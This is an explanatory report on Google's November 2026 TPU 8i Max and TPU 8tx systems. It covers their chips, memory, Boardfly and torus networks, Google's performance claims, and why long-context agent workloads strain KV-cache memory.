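# Google's TPU 8i Max and TPU 8tx: AI hardware for long contexts and confidential data

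## What did Google announce in November 2026?

Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are processors that Google designs for training and running artificial intelligence models. Google built the first more than a decade ago for its own services, such as voice recognition and translation. TPUs now run Google's Gemini models, and outside customers can rent them through Google Cloud or, more recently, install them in their own data centres. On 9 November 2026 Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, announced two additions to the eighth generation of TPUs. TPU 8i Max joins two existing chips for tasks that require a model to process a very large amount of text or code at once. TPU 8tx pairs an existing chip with processors from the American company AMD to protect a customer's data and models while the hardware is working on them.

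Google had introduced the first two TPUs of the generation, TPU 8t and TPU 8i, in April 2026 at Google Cloud Next, its conference for cloud customers. The November pair brought the total to what Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, called "four new TPU systems in a single year". Two months earlier, Peddie (2026), in *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI*, had noted that Google had gone from a new TPU every two years to two in one year. Vahdat's count is looser than Peddie's because all four systems use the two chip designs from April. The November systems differ from the April ones in how Google packages, hosts or connects those chips.

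### What a TPU does

A general-purpose processor, or CPU, can run any program. It works through a list of instructions, and for a typical calculation it fetches some numbers, combines them and stores the result. Most of the work in an AI model is far more uniform, because it consists of multiplying large matrices, which are grids of numbers. One matrix holds the model's weights, the values learned in training, and another holds the input.

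Because the calculations are so uniform, a chip can reuse numbers instead of repeatedly reading them from memory. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications but involves only two million input numbers, so each is used a thousand times. A processor that fetched both numbers for every multiplication would read from memory two billion times. A TPU avoids most of those reads with a block of circuitry for matrix multiplication. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, describes this block as a "systolic array", a grid of thousands of small arithmetic units. As numbers flow through the grid, each unit multiplies, adds the product to a running total and passes the result to a neighbour without going back to memory. Programmers do not have to manage this by hand. They write in common AI frameworks such as PyTorch or JAX, and Google's compiler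 translates the code for the chip.

A TPU is too specialized to run a server by itself, so each server also contains a host CPU, an ordinary processor that starts and supervises the AI chips. 박 (2026), in *AMD, 구글 AI 반도체에 서버용 CPU 공급…AI 인프라 협력 확대*, likened the host to a conductor because it delivers data to the TPU and sets the order of the jobs. The clearest difference between TPU 8tx and the system it derives from is the host CPU.

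An AI chip's speed depends partly on how quickly memory can supply it with data. SRAM is very fast memory on the processor itself, but it takes up a lot of silicon, so chips carry little of it. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and it holds the weights and most of the working data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of SRAM and 288 gigabytes of HBM, 750 times as much. HBM's capacity is how much data it can hold, and its bandwidth is how much the processor can read from it each second. The silicon and its HBM sit together in a package, which goes onto a circuit board as one part. A package can hold more than one piece of silicon, as TPU 8i Max's does.

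Raw speed in this generation is usually measured in FP4 PFLOPS, or quadrillions of operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, but many models can do much of their arithmetic with such coarse rounding, and short numbers need less memory and simpler circuits. Tom's Hardware lists TPU 8i at 10.1 FP4 PFLOPS. This is a peak figure, and the chip runs slower whenever its arithmetic units have to wait for data.

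The largest models need more memory and compute than one chip has, so Google links TPUs over a fast, dedicated network into a pod, which can work as one machine. A pod of TPU 8t contains up to 9,600 chips. Customers can also rent part of a pod, which Google calls a slice.

### Four systems from two chips

Google made separate eighth-generation chips for training and inference. Training produces a model by running through a vast number of examples and adjusting the model's weights a little at a time. Inference uses the finished model to produce output. Google Cloud's *8th generation TPUs* argues that the needs of the two have "diverged sharply". Training needs as much computing power as possible and wide connections between chips, while real-time inference needs memory bandwidth and short delays. TPU 8t is the training chip and TPU 8i is the inference chip. Google also recommends TPU 8i for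 post-training, the later stage in which a model that has already learned from text practises on tasks and learns from the results, because much of that practice consists of generating answers, which is the same work as inference.

Both November systems are geared towards inference. TPU 8i Max is for models with very large context windows, meaning they can take into account a large amount of text, code or other input at once. Developers measure context windows in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) gives one million tokens as the standard for leading models, roughly 750,000 words or 1,500 pages. Smaller models often have limits of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. At the same ratio, 128,000 tokens is about 96,000 words, the length of a novel. A larger window puts more strain on memory because the model repeatedly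 accesses the input it has already processed.

Google ties this demand to AI agents, which are models that work on a user's behalf. An agent has to "reason, plan and execute multi-step workflows", according to Google's *We're launching two specialized TPUs for the agentic era*. For instance, an agent that repairs a fault in a large program may need the code, the error messages and a record of its earlier attempts in its context at once. Google Cloud had already named long context windows as a requirement of such work when it described the April chips. Vahdat's examples for TPU 8i Max were drug discovery, mathematics and coding.

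TPU 8tx is designed for confidential computing, which uses hardware to prevent a machine's operator from reading data while the processor works on it. Cloud companies routinely encrypt data in storage and on the network, but a processor ordinarily has to decrypt the data before using it, and someone who controls the machine could in principle read it then. Google is aiming TPU 8tx at governments and at companies in regulated industries that want to run advanced models on their most sensitive data. The model's weights need the same protection when they are a trade secret. Google emphasizes secure inference but also recommends the system for small-scale training.

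The table compares the four systems. Its entries on silicon, hosts and networks come from Tom's Hardware, and the purposes come from Google Cloud.

| System | Main purpose | Silicon | Host CPU | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | Large-scale training | TPU 8t chip | Google Axion | 3D torus |
| TPU 8i | Inference and post-training | TPU 8i chip | Google Axion | Boardfly |
| TPU 8tx | Confidential inference; small-scale training | TPU 8t chip | AMD EPYC, fifth generation | Boardfly |
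| TPU 8i Max | Inference with very large context windows | Two TPU 8i chips in one package | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Axion is Google's server CPU and uses the Arm instruction set, while AMD's EPYC processors use x86. In a 3D torus, each chip connects to its neighbours in three dimensions, and the links at the edges wrap round to the far side. Boardfly is a newer Google layout with fewer hops between distant chips.

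TPU 8i Max and TPU 8tx are reconfigured versions of existing silicon, not new designs, according to Vahdat's remarks in a Quartz article reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Unveils Two New Specialized AI Chips to Widen Its Challenge* (2026). Google also described them as existing processors redesigned for particular customers' needs, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News' *Google unveils new AI chip variants as cloud demand surges* (2026). TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* likewise identifies the silicon in TPU 8tx as that of TPU 8t. Some coverage, including Dotson's, called the products new chips, but there is little reason to doubt Google's description, since a company launching a product would normally prefer to call it new.

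Reusing the April chips let Google add two systems about half a year after the first two, even though designing a processor from scratch takes years. It also lets outsiders estimate some of the figures Google left out. But it makes the new systems depend on the supply of the April chips, which customers were still waiting for in November.

### Specifications, prices and dates

Google published few numbers. Its main technical claim is that TPU 8i Max has twice the compute, SRAM and HBM bandwidth of TPU 8i. Tom's Hardware used that claim to calculate values of about 20.2 FP4 PFLOPS, 768 megabytes of SRAM and 17.2 terabytes a second of HBM bandwidth. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody outside Google has measured these values, and the final specification could differ if, for example, two chips in one package had to run more slowly to stay cool.

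Google's list omits the capacity of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a surprising omission for a product whose selling point is long contexts. Dotson reported double the HBM, which most readers will take to mean capacity, but Google's product page mentions only bandwidth. Dotson may well be right, since two complete TPU 8i chips with all their memory would bring 576 gigabytes, but this remains a guess until Google gives a figure. On the product page, Google also promises more computing power per square foot and per watt, but gives no figure for the power a package or rack consumes.

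More specifications are missing for TPU 8tx. The Tom's Hardware comparison leaves its peak compute, HBM bandwidth, HBM capacity and SRAM blank. The figures for TPU 8t are a reasonable stand-in, since the silicon is the same, but they don't show how much the protection slows the system. According to a Reuters report in Dunya News, Google claims that TPU 8tx can run twice as fast as its predecessor and that the encryption barely reduces performance. The report does not identify the predecessor or the task, so the claim is too vague for a customer to plan a purchase around. The predecessor is probably an older generation rather than TPU 8t, because the same silicon would hardly run twice as fast with encryption added.

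Google has announced no prices either. On 14 November 2026, its product page linked to pricing only for the two older generations, Ironwood and Trillium. According to the same page, TPU 8i delivers 80% better performance per dollar than earlier generations for some large models. Outsiders cannot check that figure without a public price for TPU 8i, and there is no comparable figure for TPU 8i Max or TPU 8tx.

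Google's product page marks all four eighth-generation systems "Coming soon" and marks Ironwood and Trillium "Generally available". The "Coming soon" label is a weak guide to dates, because Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* used it for TPU 8t and TPU 8i when Google introduced them in April, and both still had it nearly seven months later.

Bloomberg reported more specifically that the new systems would launch in 2027. Kitson (2026), in *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips to step up competition*, and Slashdot repeat that timing, but both rely on Bloomberg's report, so they do not independently confirm it. The year is credible because Bloomberg had spoken to Vahdat. Neither account gives a month or quarter, or makes clear whether a launch would mean general sale or early access for selected customers.

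On 9 November, the day of Google's announcement, AMD said its EPYC processors are "now powering" the host infrastructure for TPU 8tx, according to a company statement reported in *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026). AMD was describing the machines and gave no date on which customers could rent one, so the statement doesn't establish that the system is already in service. As a supplier, AMD also has an interest in presenting a design win as a finished deployment.

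Google may have had TPU 8tx servers with AMD hosts running in some form by November 2026, perhaps for testing or its own use, and may plan to open them to customers in 2027. That would be consistent with all of the above, but it is an inference, and neither Google nor AMD has given such a schedule. It is safest for prospective customers to assume that neither the TPU 8i Max nor the TPU 8tx was available for general use in mid-November 2026.

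Even if the chips launch in 2027, customers may not be able to get them. Slashdot noted that Google has already committed all its current TPUs to customers. Kitson reported shortages of production capacity and memory, which Google hopes to ease by adding suppliers. Such shortages could especially affect TPU 8i Max, because each package uses two TPU 8i chips that Google could otherwise deploy separately.

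## Which chips are the new systems built from, and how are they wired together?

The November systems reuse the two April chips, so Google's detailed figures for those chips are the best guide to how the new systems will perform. The training chip, TPU 8t, has more computing power and a network that joins thousands of chips. The inference chip, TPU 8i, has more and faster memory and a smaller network with shorter routes.

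In the table below, the figures for the April chips come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). Those for Ironwood, the previous generation, come from *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). Both groups work at Google.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak compute | 12.6 PFLOPS (FP4) | 10.1 PFLOPS (FP4) | 4.6 PFLOPS (FP8) |
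| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB | 192 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s | 7,300 GB/s |
| SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB | 128 MB |
| Pod size | 9,600 chips | 1,152 chips | 9,216 chips |
| Network within the pod | 3D torus | Boardfly | 3D torus |

Ironwood's compute figure is for 8-bit numbers (FP8), so it is not directly comparable with the other two.

TPU 8i, the inference chip, is physically larger than TPU 8t, the training chip, and has eight stacks of HBM rather than six. Google showed both chips at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports Google's explanation that inference needs more HBM and more SRAM per unit of compute. By the figures above, TPU 8i has about 29 gigabytes of HBM per PFLOPS and TPU 8t about 17.

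### The parts of each chip

Most of the arithmetic on both chips happens in the matrix multiply unit, or MXU, which is Google's name for the systolic array. Jouppi and colleagues report that each MXU was a grid of 128 by 128 arithmetic units in 2017, and that Ironwood has four grids of 256 by 256 for 16-bit numbers, which can also act as four grids of 512 by 512 for 8-bit numbers. The eighth generation adds 4-bit numbers, which double the MXU's output again, according to Gupta and Mugazambi. Some steps need more precision. In training, for example, the system still keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because many of the adjustments are so small that coarse rounding would erase them.

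A vector unit beside the MXU handles the steps in a model that are not matrix multiplications, such as turning raw scores into probabilities. On TPU 8t, Google rebalanced the vector unit so that more of this work runs at the same time as the matrix multiplications instead of delaying them.

A TensorCore consists of an MXU, a vector unit and some SRAM. TPU 8t has one TensorCore and TPU 8i has two, according to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*. StorageReview says TPU 8i has two because inference stops and starts, so one core can calculate while the other waits for data. That may be right, but TPU 8t is the chip that departs from earlier designs, since every training TPU from 2017 to Ironwood had two TensorCores.

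**SparseCore.** TPU 8t also has SparseCores, small processors for work that a systolic array handles poorly. A recommendation model, such as one that ranks YouTube videos, stores a row of numbers for every video or user. The tables can reach a petabyte, and each recommendation needs only a few rows from scattered places, so most of the work is fetching data rather than multiplying it. SparseCores fetch and combine the rows while the MXU does other work. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that SparseCores take up about 5% of the chip's area and use about 5% of its power.

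Recommendation models fell from 61% of Google's TPU workload in 2016 to about a quarter in 2022, so the usefulness of SparseCores now depends more on a second kind of model. Many of the largest language models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, or experts, and send each token to only a few of them. This saves computation, but nobody can predict which experts the next token will need, so the chips have to sort the tokens, send them to the right experts and collect the results. StorageReview points out that this involves the same scattered fetching and combining as recommendation models, which makes SparseCores useful for training mixture-of-experts models too.

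**Collectives Acceleration Engine.** TPU 8i has a Collectives Acceleration Engine (CAE) in place of SparseCores. A collective is an operation in which several processors combine their results. For example, if four chips each hold a quarter of a weight matrix, each calculates a partial sum. They have to add the four sums and give every chip the total before any of them can start on the model's next layer. A model with 60 layers and two such exchanges per layer would need 120 exchanges, one after another, for every token it generates.

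In training, each exchange comes with so much arithmetic that its delay hardly matters. But when a model is answering only a few users, the arithmetic for each token is brief, and waiting for collectives can take up much of the time. The CAE does the adding in dedicated circuits next to the chip's network links. ServeTheHome reports that the data therefore does not have to travel to the main compute silicon or HBM and back. Google claims that this cuts the on-chip latency of collectives by up to five times. That figure does not include the time data takes to move between chips, which depends on the network.

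**SRAM.** Google says it tripled the SRAM on TPU 8i because of the KV cache, the stored results for earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the input. Vahdat described the larger SRAM as "keeping a model's active working set entirely on-chip". Google's own simulations showed a narrower benefit. *Coco* (Kushnir, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI assistant that helps Google's chip architects analyse simulations, and one of its test cases compares Ironwood with TPU 8i. The extra SRAM helped mixture-of-experts models only when they had fewer than 64 experts and the latency limit was under two seconds. The experts' weights could then be loaded into SRAM ahead of time, so the chip did not have to keep fetching them from HBM.

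The paper is a short demonstration of the assistant and does not give the size of the gain or name the models, so a separate benefit for the KV cache is still possible. The result is still a reason to doubt that more SRAM speeds up every model. That doubt also applies to TPU 8i Max, where Google doubles the SRAM again.

### How much arithmetic per byte?

Dividing a chip's peak compute by its HBM bandwidth gives the number of operations it must perform on each byte it reads in order to keep its arithmetic units busy. For TPU 8t, this is 12.6 quadrillion operations a second divided by 6.528 trillion bytes a second, or about 1,930 operations per byte. For TPU 8i, it is about 1,170.

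These ratios determine how many tokens each chip must process at once to reach its peak. One byte holds two 4-bit weights, and each weight requires two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. A byte of weights therefore provides four operations per token, so TPU 8t has to apply the same weights to about 480 tokens at once, and TPU 8i to about 290. The true thresholds are higher because this calculation ignores the time spent reading inputs and writing results.

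Training easily passes the threshold because each step runs thousands of tokens through the same weights. So does the first stage of inference, when the model reads a long prompt all at once. The threshold is harder to reach when the model writes its answer, because each new token depends on the one before, so the model can produce only one at a time for each user. With a single user, the chip performs four operations per byte, which is about 0.3% of TPU 8i's peak throughput.

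Serving many users together helps because they all share the same weights. Mixture-of-experts models reduce this benefit. If each token goes to one expert in sixteen, a chip needs sixteen times as many tokens to give each expert the same amount of work. Users also don't share most of their KV cache data, so the chip has to read that data separately for each user.

Peak compute is therefore a poor guide to how fast a chip generates answers. With 100 users on a model that is not split into experts, memory bandwidth would limit both chips. TPU 8i's higher bandwidth would make it about 32% faster than TPU 8t, even though its peak compute is 20% lower. In a training job limited by arithmetic, TPU 8t would be about 25% faster. Vahdat notes that both chips can run either kind of work. These percentages roughly indicate how much faster the better-suited chip would be, ignoring differences in price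 and network.

Ironwood's threshold, calculated for 8-bit weights, is about 320 tokens. TPU 8i is therefore close to Ironwood's balance between arithmetic and memory bandwidth, while TPU 8t has much more arithmetic relative to its bandwidth. TPU 8t even has about 11% less HBM bandwidth than Ironwood, despite having 12.5% more capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*, citing an analysis by the trade publication Next Platform, attributes the lower bandwidth to a choice of slower memory that is cheaper and easier to manufacture. This is a sensible way to save money on a training chip.

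### The 3D torus

The largest models are split across many chips, which constantly exchange partial results. Both April chips have 19.2 terabits a second of bandwidth for links within the pod, which Google describes as double Ironwood's. Jouppi and colleagues list Ironwood with six links of 100 gigabytes a second in each direction, a total of 4.8 terabits a second each way, so the 19.2 figure must count traffic in both directions. One way, it comes to 1.2 terabytes a second, about a seventh of TPU 8i's HBM bandwidth, so a chip gets data from another chip much more slowly than from its own memory.

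The layout of the links determines how many chips a message has to pass through. In a ring, each chip is linked to two neighbours. A message can go either way round, so in a ring of 16 chips the farthest chip is eight hops away. In a 2D torus, the chips form a grid in which every row and column closes into a ring. A 3D torus adds a third direction, which gives each chip six neighbours.

A message crosses a 3D torus one dimension at a time and takes the shorter way round each ring. In a block of 8 by 8 by 16, which has 1,024 chips, the longest path is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. *Shiftfly* (Krause, 2026) estimates that the longest path in a full TPU 8t pod, which is much larger, is about 33 hops, using a pod shape inferred from the number of chips.

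Long paths do little harm in training because most traffic travels only between neighbouring chips. After each step, the chips have to add up the weight adjustments that each has calculated. In a ring, every chip receives a piece of the total from one neighbour, adds its own numbers and passes the piece to the next. All the links are busy at once, and each transfer covers a single hop. According to StorageReview, developers typically use one direction of the torus for copies of the model that work on different data, another for slices of each matrix, and the third for successive groups of layers.

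Google assembles its torus pods from cubes of 4 by 4 by 4 chips. In Ironwood, electrical cables connect the 64 chips inside a cube, and 96 optical links run from its six faces to optical circuit switches, which steer light with tiny mirrors. The switches complete the torus's rings and let Google build a customer's slice from cubes anywhere in the pod and swap out a cube that fails. An Ironwood pod has 144 cubes, enough for four large jobs of 32 cubes each and 16 spares. TPU 8t keeps the optical switches, which can replace a bad chip with a spare before the job resumes from its last saved state.

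Training jobs too large for one pod run across several, connected by Virgo, Google's new data centre network. According to *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026), Virgo can connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or about 14 pods, in one data centre, and more than a million chips across several sites. Each chip has 400 gigabits a second for traffic outside its pod, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026). Even if that figure counts only one direction, a chip has just a twenty-fourth as much bandwidth outside the pod as inside it, so developers have good reason to keep the heaviest traffic within a pod.

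### Boardfly

TPU 8t uses the torus, as Gupta and Mugazambi's specifications show and SemiAnalysis' *Boardfly* confirms, though some press reports wrongly say that both April chips use Boardfly. The 8t silicon runs on Boardfly only in TPU 8tx.

Google developed Boardfly because a torus is poorly suited to the traffic that mixture-of-experts models create. When a model writes an answer, each token may need experts on any chip in the group, and the results have to come back before the model can continue. In this all-to-all traffic, the messages that travel farthest hold up everything else. Vahdat told ITPro that Google's usual way of connecting chips "didn't support latency, it supported throughput".

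Boardfly is based on Dragonfly, a supercomputer network from 2008. It has three levels:

- **Board.** Four chips share a board, which has 16 links to the outside.
- **Group.** Eight boards form a group of 32 chips. Copper cables connect every board directly to every other, using 11 of each board's 16 outside links.
- **Pod.** Each board has five links left, which gives the group 40 optical connections. Optical circuit switches use 35 of them to connect the group directly to each of the other 35 groups in the pod.

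The total is 36 groups of 32 chips, or 1,152. Only 1,024 of these are active at a time. Google does not say what the other 128 are for, but they are probably spares, like the extra cubes in an Ironwood pod.

Gupta and Mugazambi give the longest path in this network as seven hops, which Krause breaks down as follows. A message may first need one hop to reach the chip on its own board that has the right copper cable. The second hop follows that cable to the board with the optical link to the destination group, and the third reaches the chip on that board where the link begins. The fourth hop crosses to the other group, where up to three more hops like the first three bring the message to its destination.

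The count of seven hops assumes that each chip on a board has a direct link to the other three. This matches the caption of Gupta and Mugazambi's diagram, which describes the four chips as fully connected. In their text, however, they call the board a "four-chip ring", in which opposite corners would be two hops apart.

Going from 16 hops to seven is a reduction of 56%, but Google has used a better torus than this baseline. Google Cloud's documentation for TPU v4, an older generation, lists "twisted" versions of some shapes, including 8 by 8 by 16, for all-to-all traffic. In a twisted torus, a ring closes at a point some way along another direction instead of where it began, which creates shortcuts. If both short directions close with a shift of eight places along the long one, the longest path falls from 16 hops to 12. Boardfly's seven hops would still be 42% fewer.

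Google's claim about speed is more cautious than its claim about hops. Gupta and Mugazambi say that Boardfly achieves "up to a 50% improvement in latency for communication-intensive workloads", but they do not name the model, the number of users or the system they compared it with. If that system was Ironwood, some of the gain would come from links that are twice as fast rather than from the new layout. It is also unclear whether the 50% applies to communication alone or to the whole response. If communication takes up 40% of the response time, halving communication time would shorten the response by only 20%.

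Google's simulations provide better evidence for the mechanism. Kushnir and colleagues simulated a mixture-of-experts model spread over many chips on both networks, keeping the number of requests and the division of the model the same. Switching from the torus to Boardfly moved the bottleneck from the network to the chips' own arithmetic. This supports Google's reasoning but doesn't confirm the 50%, because Kushnir and colleagues published no latencies and a torus might do better with the model divided differently.

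### Why Google kept the torus for training

Direct connections between all groups become impractical as a pod grows. With 40 optical connections, a group can reach at most 40 others, which limits this design to 41 groups, or 1,312 chips. A Boardfly pod as large as TPU 8t's would have 300 groups, each needing 299 connections. In a torus, each chip needs six links regardless of the pod's size.

Google could get around the limit by connecting several Boardfly pods through another level. Krause modelled such a network and found a longest path of 15 hops at both 4,608 and 18,432 chips, less than half the estimate for TPU 8t's torus. Hop count is therefore unlikely to be why Google kept the torus, and bandwidth is a better explanation. In Krause's model, the 32 chips in a group share five optical links to other pods, which would be a severe bottleneck for the huge, regular transfers of a training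 job. A torus has no such bottleneck, and its links match the ring pattern of training traffic.

A torus is also easier to program because the whole pod is one level. Jouppi and colleagues list this among its main advantages over networks whose speed and delay vary from one level to the next. Boardfly is such a network, although Google's compiler is meant to hide the differences from developers.

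### Google's claims against Ironwood

Google has published several comparisons between the April chips and Ironwood, all based on its own figures. Most omit the details an outsider would need to repeat them. Independent benchmarks exist for Ironwood but not yet for its successors.

A TPU 8t pod should have about 1.4 times the compute of its predecessor, Ironwood, when both use 8-bit numbers. The most prominent claim, that it has nearly three times the compute, compares 4-bit operations on the new pod with 8-bit operations on the old one. *Google Cloud unveils eighth-generation TPUs built to support an agentic era* (Hale, 2026) gives the two figures as 121 and 42.5 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 PFLOPS), and the table in Jouppi and colleagues' paper shows that the second is for 8-bit operations. Since 4-bit numbers double the MXU's output, a TPU 8t pod should manage about 60 exaflops at 8 bits.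 Developers who can train in 4 bits will get the larger gain, and others should get a gain closer to the smaller one.

The same problem may affect the claim that TPU 8t delivers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's performance per dollar in large-scale training. TPU 8t's peak compute is also about 2.7 times Ironwood's (12.6 to 4.6). The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that shorter numbers account for much of the improvement.

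The 80% gain in performance per dollar that Google Cloud's product page gives for TPU 8i is an upper limit. Gupta and Mugazambi write "up to" 80%, "particularly at low-latency targets for large MoE models" (mixture-of-experts models). The raw hardware has improved much less. At the same number format, TPU 8i should have only about 9% more peak compute than Ironwood, and its HBM bandwidth is 18% higher. The rest of the gain would have to come from 4-bit numbers, the extra SRAM, the CAE, the network or a lower price. Several of these help most when a large model has to answer quickly. A company that runs a small model overnight, with no one waiting for the answers, would probably gain less.

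Google also claims up to twice the performance per watt for both chips, and ten times faster access to storage for TPU 8t. The storage gain comes partly from a direct path between storage and the TPU's memory, which bypasses the host CPU.

Google designed TPU 8t for a "goodput" of more than 97%. Goodput is the share of a system's time spent on useful training, after losses to failures and restarts. Google reached 97% when it trained the first Gemini models on TPU v4, but only 93% for Gemini 2.5, which used several larger pods in more than one data centre. Reaching 97% on pods of 9,600 chips would therefore be a real improvement, but so far it is only a target.

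## Why do long contexts and groups of agents run short of memory?

A model stores its results for earlier tokens in a KV cache, which grows with the length of the context. Each conversation or agent needs its own cache, so a chip that serves many agents can fill its HBM while most of its computing power sits idle.

### Reading the input and writing the answer

Inference has two phases, prefill, when the model processes the whole input at once, and decode, when it writes the answer one token at a time. Ma and Patterson (2026), both at Google, explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that computing power often limits prefill, while memory limits decode.

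The difference comes from how much work a chip can do with each weight it reads. In an example from *AgentPerfBench* (2026), Nvidia's H100 chip runs 80 requests, each with 512 tokens of input. During prefill, 40,960 tokens pass through each layer together, so the chip uses every weight many thousands of times. During decode, only 80 tokens pass through together, one per request, and the chip performs about 78 operations per byte of weights. An H100 needs 295 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, so decode leaves about three quarters of its computing power unused.

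*FengHuang* (2025) estimates that Qwen3, a family of Chinese open-weight models, needs roughly 100 times as much data per operation in decode as in prefill. The difference is smaller for mixture-of-experts models because each expert receives only some of the input tokens, so memory can limit the speed of prefill too.

### The KV cache

To write the next token, a model uses a step called attention to work out which earlier tokens matter. In each layer, it computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then averages those tokens' values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match well.

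A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. The model can store them instead of recalculating them at every step. The size of this store is:

**bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number**

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Heads are separate attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value.

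A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and one byte per number needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 1 = 163,840 bytes, or about 164 kilobytes, for each token. A context of one million tokens needs about 164 gigabytes, although the text itself would fit in about four megabytes.

These are the dimensions of Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. The model has 64 query heads in groups of eight, and each group shares the same keys and values. Without that sharing, the cache for a million tokens would be eight times as large, about 1.3 terabytes.

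At one byte per weight, the model's 70 billion weights take up another 70 gigabytes. One user with a million-token context would therefore fill 234 of the 288 gigabytes of HBM on a TPU 8i, and a second such user would not fit. (Llama 2 itself accepts only 4,096 tokens, so this is an illustration of size rather than a real deployment.)

Long answers also enlarge the cache. *Combating the Memory Walls* (2025) describes a writing task in which prefill ends at about 5,000 tokens and the model's output then extends the context to 85,000.

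### What a batch of requests can share

Requests that a chip serves together, called a batch, share the model's weights but not their caches. For a model that is not split into experts, the amount of data the chip reads per token is:

**data per token = weights ÷ number of requests + cache per request**

In the example model, a request with 128,000 tokens has a cache of about 21 gigabytes. A chip serving it alone reads 70 + 21 = 91 gigabytes for each token. With ten such requests, it reads 7 + 21 = 28 gigabytes per token. Each further request reduces this figure by less, because the chip must still read a 21-gigabyte cache for each token. A million-token request needs at least 164 gigabytes per token, however many other requests the chip serves at the same time.

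Memory capacity usually stops the batch from growing long before that. *AgentPerfBench* finds that an H100, with 80 gigabytes of HBM, runs out of space at about 14 simultaneous 32,000-token requests. By the paper's ratio of about one operation per byte for each request, the chip would need roughly 300 requests to keep its arithmetic units busy, so the memory shortage also leaves computing power unused. Once memory is full, the operator has to run fewer requests, move some caches elsewhere, or delete them and recompute them later.

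### How much memory agents use

Agents reach these limits sooner than chatbots because they work with longer contexts. *Lachesis* (2026) puts the peak context of an agent workload at 29 times that of a conventional chatbot. A lead agent may also hand parts of a task to sub-agents, so a single user can need several large caches at once.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. An agent calls its model again after each tool it uses, such as a search or a test run. In the median call, the model drew on 119,000 tokens from the cache, read 875 new ones and wrote 214. In the example model, that cache would take up about 19 gigabytes. The chip would read it once for each of the 214 tokens written, or about four terabytes of data. The real models' dimensions are not public, so they may read much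 less data.

The same figures suggest an exception to the rule that compute limits prefill. If a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to one expert in sixteen, each expert receives only about 55 of the 875 new tokens. TPU 8i needs about 290 tokens per expert to reach its peak compute speed, so it would fall well short unless it processed several agents' inputs together.

The best evidence on total memory comes from *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026), which studied more than 121 million model calls in four Microsoft services. One of them, Deep Research, answers questions through a long series of searches and model calls. Its median context grew from about 10,000 tokens on the first call to 68,000 on the thirtieth.

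Microsoft keeps its models' designs confidential, so Arya and colleagues assumed the dimensions of Llama 2 70B and two bytes per number. On those assumptions, the median Deep Research session's cache peaked at 25.7 gibibytes (about 28 gigabytes), and one session in a hundred needed more than 81.6 gibibytes. Keeping every open session's cache in HBM would have taken 501.8 terabytes, the HBM capacity of about 1,740 TPU 8i chips.

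That total is an upper bound because it counts each session at its largest size from its first call to its last, even if the user left for days in between. The service was running the model during only 5.6% of that time. Deleting caches after an idle hour cut the total to 140.8 terabytes and only slightly raised the share of calls that had to recompute their context, from 4.07% to 4.53%. Deleting them after an idle minute raised that share to 14.1%. About half of that rise came from pauses while the agent was still working on a request, and the rest from pauses before the user's next message.

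Smaller memory budgets cause far more recomputation. Arya and colleagues replayed the busiest hour with a tenth of the memory it needed. When the system deleted the caches that had gone unused for longest, 63% of calls had to recompute their context. Even when deletions were based on perfect knowledge of future calls, 31% still had to.

When agents run in parallel, a busy system may delete one agent's cache while that agent waits for a tool, to make room for another agent. It then has to recompute the cache moments later, which slows the agents down. *ThunderAgent* (2026) found that this made requests take up to 7.14 times as long in tests with coding agents on 16 H100 chips.

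Human pauses have a similar effect. *TokTier* (2026) calculates from the *TraceLab* data that the cached share of the input averaged 96% when the previous call was less than a minute earlier, but 17% after more than an hour. According to Zhu and colleagues, the coding agents' models reprocessed 3.8 old tokens in prefill because of lost caches for every new token they processed.

### When agents can share a cache

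Agents working on the same codebase can share part of a cache if their inputs start with exactly the same tokens. *EfficientAgent* (2026) explains that they can reuse the cache only for this shared prefix, which ends at the first token that differs. Each token's key and value depend on all the tokens before it, so the same file produces different keys and values when different text comes before it.

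The order of the input therefore matters. Suppose ten agents each begin with the same instructions and the same 200,000 tokens of code, and then add 50,000 tokens of their own. The example model would need about 410 gigabytes with separate caches, but only about 115 if the agents shared the cache for the common prefix. If each agent's name appeared in the first line, they could share almost none of the cache, and the model would again need about 410 gigabytes.

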